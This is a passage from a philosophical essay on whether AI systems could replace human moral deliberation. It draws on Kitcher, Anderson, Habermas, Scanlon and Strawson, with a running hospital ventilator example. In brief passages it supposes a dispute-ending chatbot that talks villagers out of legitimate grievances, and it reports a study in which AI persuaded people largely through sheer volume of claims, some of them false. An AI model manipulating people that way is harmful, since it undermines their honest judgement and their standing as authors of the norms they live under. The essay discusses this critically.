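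### Kitcher on ethics without experts

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, developed Dewey's approach into a theory of what ethics is in *The Ethical Project* (2011). His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) starts with our human ancestors, whose social life he thinks resembled that of chimpanzees and bonobos. He calls an animal a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in others, without expecting to benefit later. Such altruism allowed our ancestors to live in groups, but it was patchy, and its failures led to fights and long bouts of peacemaking. Kitcher argues that ethics began when members of small bands discussed rules to remedy those failures, such as sharing food and not starting fights, and learned to order themselves to follow them. He admits that evidence from the period is thin, and for many later steps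 he claims only that they could have happened this way.

Kitcher calls ethics a social technology and compares moral progress with progress in transport. Engineers make progress by solving the problems of existing vehicles, not by approaching an ideal vehicle, and each solution brings new problems, such as the need for roads and traffic signals. Similarly, a society makes ethical progress when its norms perform the functions of ethics better, starting with the original function of remedying failures of altruism. Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of this progress. A moral claim is true if people would adopt the matching rule while making progress and would keep it however much further progress they made. He expects a few vague generalisations to meet this standard, such as that it is wrong to start violence. In *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* (2012), Matthew Braddock and Alexander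 Rosenberg doubt that moral progress will last long enough to support this kind of objectivity.

Kitcher's main historical example is John Woolman, an American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did so and felt, in his own words, "afflicted in his mind". Kitcher finds nothing in Woolman's journal that resembles the glowing screen that led Wilhelm Röntgen to discover X-rays. Thousands of Woolman's neighbours had dealt in slaves without feeling troubled, and Woolman became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers and with its defenders. Kitcher concludes that people do not discover moral truths by a special form of perception or reasoning, and that ethics therefore has no experts. He thinks philosophers, himself included, can only make proposals for everyone else to discuss.

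If that is right, an AI system is no moral expert either, however well it scores on tests. It may still know more than the other participants about ventilators, epidemics and what patients in other countries have said. Kitcher thinks moral discussion goes wrong when people are mistaken about the facts, the consequences of their actions or what others want, and a machine could help with all of these. He also wants participants to adjust their preferences in response to one another's, then to other people's reactions, then to reactions to those reactions. No group of humans could do this for eight billion people, though a machine might be able to simulate it. But Kitcher says that even his own guess about what such a discussion would endorse needs checking against real discussions that come as close as possible to the ideal, and a simulation would need the same check.

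Kitcher, however, defines progress by how well norms perform their functions, so if a machine found a rule that remedied failures of altruism without making anything else worse, adopting it would be progress even if nobody had discussed it. Discussion becomes harder to replace when functions conflict. According to Kitcher, ethics has acquired a second function, opening up richer human lives, which can conflict with responding equally to everyone's wishes. He proposes an egalitarian way to resolve the conflict, but says that people must ratify any such ideal in a discussion that meets his standards. At the hospital, people would not need to ratify a change that saves lives and harms nobody. The narrow vote for a lottery over first come, first served looks more like a conflict of functions, and on Kitcher's view a machine could propose an answer but could not settle the matter for the voters.

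### Abolition as an experiment

Kitcher himself points out an awkward feature of his example, that enslaved people had no place in the conversation Woolman started. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives them a much larger part. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how a society can tell whether a change in its norms is progress without assuming that its new opinions are correct. She answers that people have reason to trust the change if they made it by a process that corrects bias or tests alternatives in practice.

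Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition with John Newton, who captained slave ships before he wrote the words of "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises the story. Newton was devout while he traded in slaves and had no scruples about it. He came to look back on it with horror only late in life, after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade. Plenty of private reflection, guided by a demanding religion, had not been enough, because nobody had made him answer for what he did. By the 1790s abolitionists were organising mass petitions and a boycott of sugar from slave plantations, and in late December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted. Anderson treats such action, as well as talk, as part of moral inquiry.

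Parliament passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, called it a "mighty experiment". Planters had said that free Black people would not work. When Jamaican sugar production fell after emancipation, many people in Britain decided the experiment had gone badly. But much of the fall occurred because freed people preferred to farm their own land, which they saw as the purpose of being free. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson examines what people thought such experiments were testing in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of their labour helped shape society's understanding of freedom.

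If the Colonial Office had owned a superb AI system in 1840 and told it to measure the success of emancipation in tons of sugar, the system would have correctly reported a failure by that measure. It might have suggested other measures if officials had asked, whereas the freed people did so without being asked. Anderson claims that systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can take part in both setting up an experiment and interpreting its results.

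Anderson's pragmatism relies heavily on abolition, which is only one moral change, even though it took place in several societies. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign to circumstances that the American Revolution created. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with him, reports his view that no earlier society had seen a lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery. This suggests that societies can go for thousands of years without testing a norm that badly needs testing, which should worry anyone who trusts inquiry to correct itself. It doesn't show that the experiment supported the wrong conclusion, since a scientist can think of a good hypothesis by accident.

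### Machines as tools of inquiry and as its owners

The pragmatist case for using machines follows from that worry. If moral learning is slow because few people notice the trouble, imagine alternatives or hear from those who suffer, a tool that helps with any of these is welcome. An AI system could read every complaint the hospital receives, including those in languages no committee member speaks. It could help a patient with little schooling turn "it wasn't right" into an objection the committee can answer. It could also help with bias by giving the committee the same case twice, with only the patient's disability changed, and showing members where their decisions differ.

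The case against delegation begins when the machine takes over the inquiry by defining the problem, choosing the ends and judging whether the result is good enough. People would still live with the consequences, but their reactions would no longer lead to revisions unless the machine's designers had arranged for that. Widespread reliance on one model would also limit experiments in living, which require some people to live differently from others. If a thousand hospitals adopt the same model's rules, they run one experiment where they might have run dozens, and none of them can learn from a nearby hospital that does things differently.

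A defender of machines could answer that a model could produce variety on purpose. It could assign the lottery to half the hospitals and first come, first served to the rest, then compare the results far more carefully than any historian can compare Jamaica with Haiti. The research design is hard to fault, but Anderson's condition still applies. Patients who have no say in what counts as a good result are subjects of the experiment, not participants in the inquiry, and the planters' sugar accounts show how much it can matter who defines a good result.

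Calling a machine a tool does not guarantee that people remain in charge of the inquiry. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2023), in *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics*, draw on Peirce and Dewey to criticise the idea that technology is neutral and that its effects depend only on how people use it. They argue that AI systems carry values and change how people deal with one another. A complaints system that sorts objections into "clinical", "administrative" and "other" does part of the committee's work before the committee meets. The pragmatist remedy is to treat the tool as one more hypothesis and test it by asking patients whether their complaint reached anyone in a form they recognise.

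### Rorty's quilt

Peirce expected inquirers to agree in the end, at least on questions that have answers. Other pragmatists do without that expectation. Richard Rorty compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers writing in a personal capacity, build an approach to AI on this comparison in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on a single ethics.

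Leibo and colleagues think people can do ethics and AI safety without assuming that moral views converge, just as geometers can replace Euclid's parallel postulate and get a different but equally consistent geometry. They treat norms, courts, parliaments and habits of compromise as social technologies that let people live together while they go on disagreeing. For AI, they recommend systems that fit their context, keep adapting, can be customised by communities, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one. Two hospitals in different towns might then keep different rules for settling ties, without anyone presuming that either was mistaken.

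Leibo and colleagues say that whether people would converge is partly an empirical question, and they point to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. This is fair evidence about real people but weak evidence about ideal conditions, which hardly anyone has come close to. Kitcher uses that point to argue that we shouldn't be too quick to rule agreement out. Leibo and colleagues also say that what we call facts depend on culturally contingent norms of evidence, whereas Kitcher thinks a discussion is defective if it rests on false beliefs about the world. Disagreement about facts can be especially hard to accommodate, since a hospital can tolerate two views about lotteries more easily than two views about whether oxygen helps.

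If there is no convergence, the case for deferring to a machine because it can see further loses its basis, since there is nothing in particular for it to see. A machine could still be good at keeping the peace. But peace is a modest aim, and Leibo and colleagues list coercion and inertia, alongside legitimacy and self-interest, among the things that can hold a society together. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 kept free and slave states in one union for decades, and enslaved people suffered for it. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), concedes that shared standards of appropriate behaviour can also stabilise bad behaviour. In the later paper, Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and cite widely held condemnations of acts such as war crimes. They defend these as practical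 and historically contingent principles that protect coexistence, but that defence offers little basis for objecting to slavery in a society whose coexistence depends on it.

### A community content with injustice

That is a form of the old complaint that pragmatists are relativists who won't admit it. If a norm is good when it solves a community's problem, and the community decides what its problem is, then a slave society that sees its problem as a shortage of obedient labour could count whipping slaves as a good norm, and everyone with a say might be content with it.

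Kitcher can reply that a society may have an ethical problem even if it is content. Masters who ignore the wishes of slaves fail to respond to other people, and on his account ethics exists to remedy such failures, whether or not the rulers notice them. Allen Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, finds an ambiguity in this account. Kitcher sometimes says that the function of ethics is to remedy failures of altruism because of the trouble they cause, and sometimes that it is to remedy them whether or not they cause trouble. A caste system that kept the peace for centuries would perform the first function well but fail at the second. To fault it on the second ground, Kitcher needs a reason, other than our dislike of caste, to think that ethics has that function.

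Anderson replies that the contentment of the powerful is poor evidence, because power lets them ignore objections. Everyone else's silence is no better when speaking is dangerous. She tests a norm by asking how the community came to accept it and whether those at the bottom could challenge it, and a slave society plainly fails. It is harder to judge a community where the people at the bottom also say they are content. They may have learned to expect little, or never have seen anyone like them live otherwise. Anderson would sensibly want to know what happens when some of them try another way of life, but a contented community may never find out.

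AI systems could push such a community either way. A chatbot might tell a woman in a village where wives may not own land that women two valleys away do own it, and how that has turned out. It might also soothe her. Developers who reward a system for ending disputes could get one that is very good at talking people out of their grievances, and the village would lose the evidence those grievances provided. Its norms would then seem to be working, both to the villagers and to an outside observer.

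Slaveholders knew that slaves suffered, and their newspapers even carried notices that described runaways' scars. But slaveholders could still deny that a slave's pain gave them any reason to stop. Misak would call this a failure of inquiry, yet no experiment could have shown them otherwise, because they and the slaves would have had to agree on whose complaints counted before they could agree on the result. The pragmatists' method therefore relies on the principle that people who have to live under a norm are entitled to an answer when they object to it, and the pragmatists did not get that principle from experiment.

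## Deliberation as justification to everyone affected

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, looked for that principle in the practice of arguing. He thought that people who sincerely try to convince one another already accept that they owe each other reasons. In his view, a norm is justified partly by the agreement that the people affected reach through deliberation, so a machine that worked out the right answer alone would leave the norm only partly justified.

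### Habermas's two principles

In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) states two principles. The discourse principle (D) is that norms can claim validity only if they "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse", a discussion in which people give reasons for and against a norm and try to convince everyone. The universalization principle (U) is the test for moral norms in particular. Such a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, "the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance" for each individual's "interests and value-orientations".

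Under (U), the hospital committee has to consider both how many patients a lottery would save and how people with different values would see it. A devout patient might think that drawing lots leaves the matter to God, while a doctor might think that it abandons her duty to judge. Habermas also wants people to accept a norm because the reasons for it convince them from everyone's point of view. A bargain doesn't meet this standard. If rich residents paid for a new wing and everyone else agreed in return to let them have ventilators first, each side would have accepted the rule for its own advantage.

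Habermas thinks that anyone who argues assumes that nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, that everyone has an equal chance to speak, that people mean what they say, and that only the better reasons determine who agrees. It would make no sense, for example, for a chairman to send a committee's disabled members home and then announce that the committee had convinced everyone. Habermas hoped to derive his universalization principle, (U), from these assumptions together with the idea of justifying a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, none of his critics and perhaps one of his followers think the derivation works, and he later presented (U) as a hypothesis instead.

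Habermas also concedes that the assumptions of argument bind people only while they argue. A slaveholder who debates slavery with his neighbours but excludes his slaves breaks the rules of argument, while one who declines to argue at all does not. He still gets closer than the pragmatists to explaining why people who object are entitled to an answer.

### Why one thinker is not enough

Immanuel Kant's test for a moral rule was whether a person could will that everyone follow it, and a person can apply that test alone. Habermas thinks Kant could believe this only because he assumed that people's lives and interests were similar enough for anyone to imagine being anyone else. In a society with many religions and ways of life, each person has to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves, and others can't reliably do it for them.

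That is a point about accuracy, and a machine that had read millions of people's accounts of their lives might meet it.

Habermas has another reason for requiring people's actual agreement. He calls each person's "yes" or "no" nonsubstitutable. Agreement on a factual claim after a good discussion only indicates that the claim is true, but agreement on a moral norm, he says, makes a "constructive contribution" to the norm's validity, because people also author the norms they live under. He is therefore a constructivist who wants people to carry out the procedure themselves, so even a perfect simulation of their agreement would not be enough.

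Still, (D) requires only that norms *could* meet with acceptance. The two hospitals have identical rules, so if patients at one could accept them after argument, presumably patients at the other could too. The machine hospital's rules would then pass (D) as written, although nobody has argued about them. The committee hospital chose the lottery by a narrow vote, so its rule was far from accepted by everyone concerned. The outvoted members may have agreed that a vote was a fair way to finish, but that doesn't mean they accepted the lottery.

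No hospital could hold the discussion that Habermas describes, because the people affected by a ventilator rule include patients in comas, next year's patients and children who have not been born. Habermas lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a real discussion could then shrink to two people imagining everybody else, and it is hard to see why that is so much better than one person doing it. The remaining difference is that each of the two can say when the other has imagined her point of view wrongly.

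The philosopher Christopher McMahon argues that joint judgement is incoherent if everyone must wait for everyone else's verdict before judging, since then nobody has a reason to judge anything. He adds that if a norm holds only while everyone accepts it, nobody can violate it. A doctor who gave her brother the last ventilator could say that she had stopped accepting the rule against doing so, so it was no longer valid and she had done nothing wrong. Habermas can answer that she withdrew her acceptance for a bad reason and *could* still accept the rule in a proper discussion. That seems right, but it moves him towards hypothetical agreement, which is the kind a machine is best suited to working out.

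### Scanlon on reasonable rejection

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon also thinks that morality concerns what people can justify to one another, but he doesn't require them to agree. In 1998 he wrote that an act is wrong if it would conflict with any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

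He had good reasons not to rely on actual agreement. Some people are too generous. An elderly woman may sincerely say that the young should always come first, and if actual acceptance were the test, her kindness would help to justify a rule under which doctors abandoned her. Others are too stubborn, like a surgeon who vetoes every rule that doesn't put surgeons first. Asking what each person could *reasonably* reject avoids both problems.

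Suppose a draft rule ranks every disabled patient below every patient without a disability. A wheelchair user with healthy lungs can object that she would lose her chance of survival because of a disability that doesn't affect it. The people who benefit from the rule can object only that, without it, they would lose an unearned advantage over her. Her objection is stronger, so the rule fails, even if she has never heard of it. At the committee hospital, it mattered that a wheelchair user was in the room because the others had missed her objection, but for Scanlon the objection was already a good one before she raised it.

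A machine could in principle do this work by listing the people affected, setting out what each could say against each rule, and comparing the objections. Its verdict would again be hard to check, because people who disagree about a rule usually disagree about whose objection is reasonable. But the verdict would be the right sort of thing, an estimate of something that doesn't depend on people actually meeting. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

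So if Scanlon is right, the machine hospital's rules are as well justified as its neighbour's, but if Habermas is right, at least when he emphasises authorship, the machine's rules are a proposal that someone still has to put to the patients.

On Scanlon's view, people could object to how a hospital makes its rules as well as to the rules themselves. A patient might reasonably reject any principle that let managers decide who gets a ventilator without hearing from patients. If so, a machine that followed Scanlon's method carefully enough might report that the managers should not simply adopt its answer. Adopting the ventilator rules that way could wrong patients even if the rules were faultless.

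### Estimating the agreement by machine

Some AI researchers want to build systems around hypothetical agreement. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from an ideal in which everyone affected negotiates with perfect information and unlimited time. Since such a negotiation never happens, they propose that an AI system approximate its result, spending more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual.

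The system has several ways to do this. Real people can bargain, which is slow and expensive. The system can simulate the bargain by modelling what each person wants. It can ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. Or, most cheaply, it can apply a rule that an earlier bargain produced. One way to score an arrangement *x* is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together everyone's gains compared with having no agreement:

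Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δu₁(x) is the first person's gain, and so on. Because the score is the product of these gains, an arrangement scores badly if it gives anyone almost no gain.

Levine and colleagues don't discuss ventilators, but their method can be applied to them with invented numbers. Suppose that without a rule, ventilators would go to the patients whose relatives pushed hardest. Compared with that, ranking patients strictly by likelihood of survival raises a typical healthy resident's chance of surviving a severe infection by 30 percentage points, and that of a resident with chronic lung disease by 2. A lottery raises their chances by 15 and 10 points. The ranking has the higher total gain, 32 against 25, but the lottery has the higher product of the two gains, 150 against 60.

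If the resident with lung disease has very pushy relatives and would do better in the scramble than under the ranking, she has no reason to agree to the ranking. The recommended rule therefore depends partly on what would happen without an agreement, and someone has to decide what that is. Timing also matters, because residents who don't yet know who will fall ill can all gain from a rule that saves more lives, but two patients who both need the last ventilator tonight can't both gain from it.

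The system also has to choose how to reach an arrangement. Levine and colleagues suggest that it pick the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting the method's costs, which include the cost of asking people what they want. It should consult people when it expects the information to be worth more than the trouble of getting it. That is the instrumental view of deliberation in a single line of algebra, because a system that could already predict everybody's answers would have no reason to ask. It is also far from Habermas, since their contract is the kind of self-interested bargain that he says moral agreement is not. (They note that other aims, including Scanlon's, could replace mutual benefit.)

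Their proposal leaves more of the bargaining to people than the algebra suggests. They think real bargaining is particularly important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. A first set of ventilator rules surely qualifies. The machine would be more useful once those rules exist. Suppose they require doctors to withdraw a ventilator at midnight, but the patient's daughter lands at one o'clock and nobody else is waiting for the ventilator. A simulated bargain would let the patient keep it until the daughter arrives, because everyone whom the midnight rule protects would agree to the exception.

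Their experiment used cases of roughly this form. One set had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, is out of reach. In half of them, the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a bargain were right almost every time but wrote the longest answers. When the instructions let a model choose its method, it tended to save the simulation for the hard cases, and was somewhat less accurate than models that always simulated. But the researchers based the correct answers on what they thought the parties would agree to, without involving any actual parties. The results show that models can follow a method of reasoning, but not whether they can predict what frightened relatives would accept.

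### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, a team led from Google DeepMind tried using an AI system called the Habermas Machine to help real people agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election. Members rated the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to draft revised versions. The members then chose among the revisions.

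The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements for the group, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterward. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British public. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

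Melanie Garson, who works on conflict resolution at University College London, worried that a minority might be too small to influence a statement that affected it badly. She also pointed out that participants had no chance to explain their feelings and so come to sympathise with people who disagreed with them. The developers acknowledged that the system could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

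The machine's name invites a harder criticism, because Habermas wanted people to convince one another and these participants never spoke to one another. If the hospital had used the machine, the wheelchair user would have typed her objection, and the others would have received a draft with a new disability clause. They might have endorsed it without learning what was wrong with the old draft. People can also endorse the same sentence for incompatible reasons, or because it is too vague to offend anyone.

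Even so, the machine mediated the discussion and did not replace it. The simulated election gave it real power over which drafts people saw, but people then read and criticised those drafts and voted on them themselves. If a hospital found that the predicted votes were nearly always right and stopped collecting real ones, it would save an afternoon and get much the same statements. It might lose very little on Scanlon's view, but on Habermas's it would lose the one step the machine could not do for it, which is having people accept or reject the statements themselves.

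Larger projects have kept real votes. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to submit ideas for the city's future and vote on one another's. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to summarise the results. The software made it possible to read about 4,000 proposals, but residents wrote them, and the city was free to ignore the summary.

### Agreement and the better argument

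Christopher Summerfield, one of the Habermas Machine's developers, has since helped to study AI systems that argue for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they had been talking to.

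The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further still. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

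The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved. The number of *accurate* claims tracked it less well, and people whose partner had told them more falsehoods were barely more likely to think they had been lied to.

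This is awkward for Habermas, who relied on the "unforced force of the better argument". Nobody coerced these participants, but much of what persuaded them seems to have been the quantity of arguments. Agreement reached this way is poor evidence that the norm could be justified to everyone, and it is hard to call the participants the norm's authors when a machine has persuaded them by producing so many arguments so quickly.

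The findings are compatible with people caring about the quality of arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that more claims may simply give a listener more chances to hear the one that matters to her. The same pattern held among the human persuaders, so agreement between people also falls short of the theory's ideal. The conversations were also about policy, between strangers and in text, and a patient's own doctor might be much harder to out-argue.

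Habermas's conditions also suggest a remedy. He required that participants have an equal chance to contribute, and one who can write five times as much in a hundredth of the time has more than an equal chance. The word limit in the experiment curbed that advantage. A committee that let an AI system argue in its meetings could also set a word limit, and could ask who had instructed the system and for what purpose.

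The hospital could also wait before voting. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. If the hospital voted right after such conversations, it might bind its patients to a rule that many of the voters would no longer support months later.

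### Participation and representation

Someone could give up the idea that agreement makes norms valid and still object to the machine hospital. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that people rightly care about procedures as well as outcomes. In his example, a cancer patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it came from a doctor or a machine. But a defendant whom a robot judge sends to prison seems to have lost something, even if a human judge's sentence would have been more biased. Tasioulas thinks the defendant has lost reciprocity between citizens, because the machine has no share in human solidarity and can't answer for its decision as a human judge can.

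A ventilator rule raises both kinds of question. How likely a patient is to survive is a question like the diagnosis, and the hospital should use whatever predicts it best. Whether likely survivors should come first is more like the sentence. The managers of the machine hospital left both questions to the machine.

Tasioulas also doubts that every moral choice has a single best answer. Several options may be reasonable with none better overall, as when someone chooses between a career in teaching and one in surgery. If the choice between a lottery and first come, first served is like that, there is no single correct answer for the machine to find, and a narrow vote is a good way to choose. He adds that taking part in public decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal members of a community. A machine can't provide that affirmation, however well it decides.

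The obvious reply is that people already live under rules others made. Most patients at the committee hospital never met the committee, and the two hospitals are the same for someone who arrives unconscious. Citizens obey statutes they have not read, and in Britain they accept the rulings of judges they did not elect. If a rule had to come from everyone it binds, almost no rule would qualify. Many people might not mind the change. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

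The reply defeats any demand that everyone take part in person, but Habermas doesn't make that demand of laws. In his account of democracy, people argue informally in newspapers, churches and associations, and their opinions reach parliament, which turns them into law. Citizens can then regard themselves as authors of laws that they did not draft. Voters can remove a representative, and a judge has to publish reasons that a higher court may reject. The arrangement counts as representation because of these connections, and the managers who typed a question into a chatbot had none of them. It is less clear how well the connections work in real countries. William Scheuerman, a political theorist, objects that Habermas doesn't explain in any detail where public argument influences what the state does.

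A machine could have such connections too. The residents of a town might argue for months about who should write the ventilator rules, conclude that committees are slow and prone to favouritism, and agree to let an AI system do it, subject to a vote every two years. (D) does not forbid this. The residents would have deliberated about whether to delegate, and the system's rules would have the same sort of authority as a central bank's interest rates. Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the arrangement, and perhaps nobody could.

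But their consent would cover only what they had considered. When a new drug changes which patients survive, or a group nobody had thought about does badly, the people affected need a way to reopen the question before the two years are up, and the others need to be willing to listen. A town can write a procedure for reopening the question into its rules, but willingness to listen depends on people still being used to arguing with one another about such things.

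## Deliberation as a way of holding one another to account

The committee hospital now requires its doctors to give a family a few hours' notice before withdrawing a ventilator. One evening a doctor promises a woman he will ring her before he withdraws her father's ventilator, but he forgets. Her father dies with none of his family there. The next morning she tells the doctor that he gave her his word. He says two other patients collapsed at about the time he meant to ring. She says he could have asked a nurse to do it. He thinks about this, agrees, and says he is sorry.

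Both the woman and the doctor already knew that doctors should keep promises to families, so hardly any of their exchange is an attempt to discover what is right. They do deliberate, since they weigh whether an emergency excuses a forgotten promise, but they do it by making claims on each other. Some philosophers think that moral claims are basically claims that one person addresses to another and that call for an answer. If so, a machine could give the woman and the doctor a perfect verdict on the missed call, and they would still have most of the claims between them left to make and answer.

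### Resentment, demands and responsibilities

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. A stranger who treads on someone's hand by accident may cause as much pain as one who does it out of contempt, but the contempt also causes resentment. Resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference. People feel indignation when the victim is somebody else, and guilt when they are at fault.

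An excuse such as "I didn't see your hand" can remove resentment by showing that the act expressed no ill will. People also stop resenting someone when they learn that he is very young or severely deluded. They then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat, train or avoid him but don't quarrel with him as an equal. Strawson thought people could take this attitude towards an ordinary adult for a while, perhaps to escape the strain of involvement, but nobody could take it towards everyone all the time and still have human relationships.

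Strawson was writing about free will. Some philosophers had defended blame and punishment as ways to regulate behaviour, and he thought this left out what people express when they blame. If the woman's reproach were only a way to make the doctor ring next time, an automatic reminder on his phone would work better. On Strawson's view, the reminder might be very useful, but she would not be using it to tell him that he had let her down.

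Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, developed the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose a man is standing on someone's foot. The victim could point out that pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it, which would give anyone who could help a reason to act. Or she could demand that he get off, which would give him a reason that depends on her authority to make the demand and his accountability to her. Darwall thinks that being morally obliged to do something always means being accountable for it to people with the authority to demand it. Blaming someone also presupposes that he can recognise the demand as legitimate and hold himself to it, which a parked car, for example, cannot do.

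For Darwall, it is enough that people *could* legitimately make the demand. The doctor would still have wronged the woman if she had been too upset to complain. On this view, accountability is part of what an obligation is, but an obligation doesn't depend on any particular conversation, so people in a town who stopped reproaching one another would still have obligations.

Margaret Urban Walker gives actual dealings between people a much larger role. In *Moral Understandings* (1998), she criticises the view that morality is a compact set of principles that anyone can apply to a case to get a verdict. She thinks morality consists of practices in which people assign, accept and sometimes dodge responsibilities. Through these practices they work out who must do what for whom, and who has to explain themselves when it doesn't happen. The hospital's rule didn't specify whether the doctor had to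 ring the family himself. When he and the woman agree that he should have asked a nurse, they settle a small part of that question between themselves, though the nurses may well have their own views.

Walker doesn't assume that existing practices are fair. In many families, people ask the mother, never the father, why a child is dirty. Powerful people can often pass on both the work and the blame, so she asks whether an arrangement would keep people's trust if everyone could see how it worked. Handing decisions to a machine could become another way to pass on blame. It could also expose existing ways of doing this, for example if an AI system showed the hospital that its managers never had to answer for anything that went wrong at night.

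### Replacing each part of the exchange

Suppose the woman never speaks to the doctor. Instead, the hospital's software compares its phone records with the times of withdrawals and sends him a message that he broke the notice rule. This could greatly help families who are too timid to complain. The hospital has the authority to demand that its doctors follow its rules, and the message can convey that demand as a speeding ticket conveys the state's. But it doesn't convey a demand from the woman. She may not know that the hospital sent it, and the doctor can't ask the software to forgive him on her behalf. If she had told a chatbot what happened and sent the doctor its draft, the reproach would have been hers, as a letter that a solicitor drafts is the client's.

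Now suppose the doctor uses a chatbot to write his excuse. It could establish from the ward's records exactly when the two patients collapsed, probably more reliably than the tired doctor could from memory. But he also claims that he forgot. If he had in fact remembered and decided that the call could wait, sending that draft would be a lie, and the chatbot could not tell this from the records. The woman might ask a chatbot whether to accept the excuse, and it might reasonably tell her, as a friend could, that people forget things in emergencies. She would still have to decide whether to let the matter go.

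The apology is harder to replace. Suppose the software detects the missed call and sends the woman a letter in the doctor's name that admits fault and promises to do better. If he never sees it, he has not apologised, however good the letter is. When he apologises himself, he gives up the defence that he had no choice, and if he forgets another family next month, people can hold his words against him. If he reads the generated letter, means all of it and signs it, he has apologised in words he didn't write, as people do with greetings cards. Many real cases will fall between these, such as when a busy doctor signs a letter because it was waiting in a queue. The woman can't tell from the page how much he meant, and once she knows such letters exist, she may also doubt the ones doctors write themselves.

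A machine could also take the place of the wrongdoer. If an automated system had withdrawn the ventilator without notice, the woman might shout at the screen, but it would be more sensible to take the objective attitude and treat the system as something for the hospital to repair, retrain or switch off. She could blame the managers who bought it, but they might truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen the fault. Philosophers call a case like this, where nobody can fairly be blamed, a responsibility gap.

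Finally, suppose her chatbot and his negotiate on their behalf and reach the same verdict that the two people reached in conversation. He was at fault, the emergency partly excuses him, and a nurse should make the calls from now on. But this time he receives a summary instead of hearing her out and admitting to her that he was wrong. A defender of delegation could say that only a comfort is missing. Strawson would say that being answerable to each other in this way is part of having a moral relationship at all. Still, drivers let their insurers settle minor collisions without speaking to each other again, and nobody thinks they have given up morality. It would be much stranger for a husband and wife to settle everything that way.

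### The life behind the words

So far, the machine has replaced people who were accountable for something. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks that machines can't properly take part in moral deliberation even as advisers. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that scientific problems do not.

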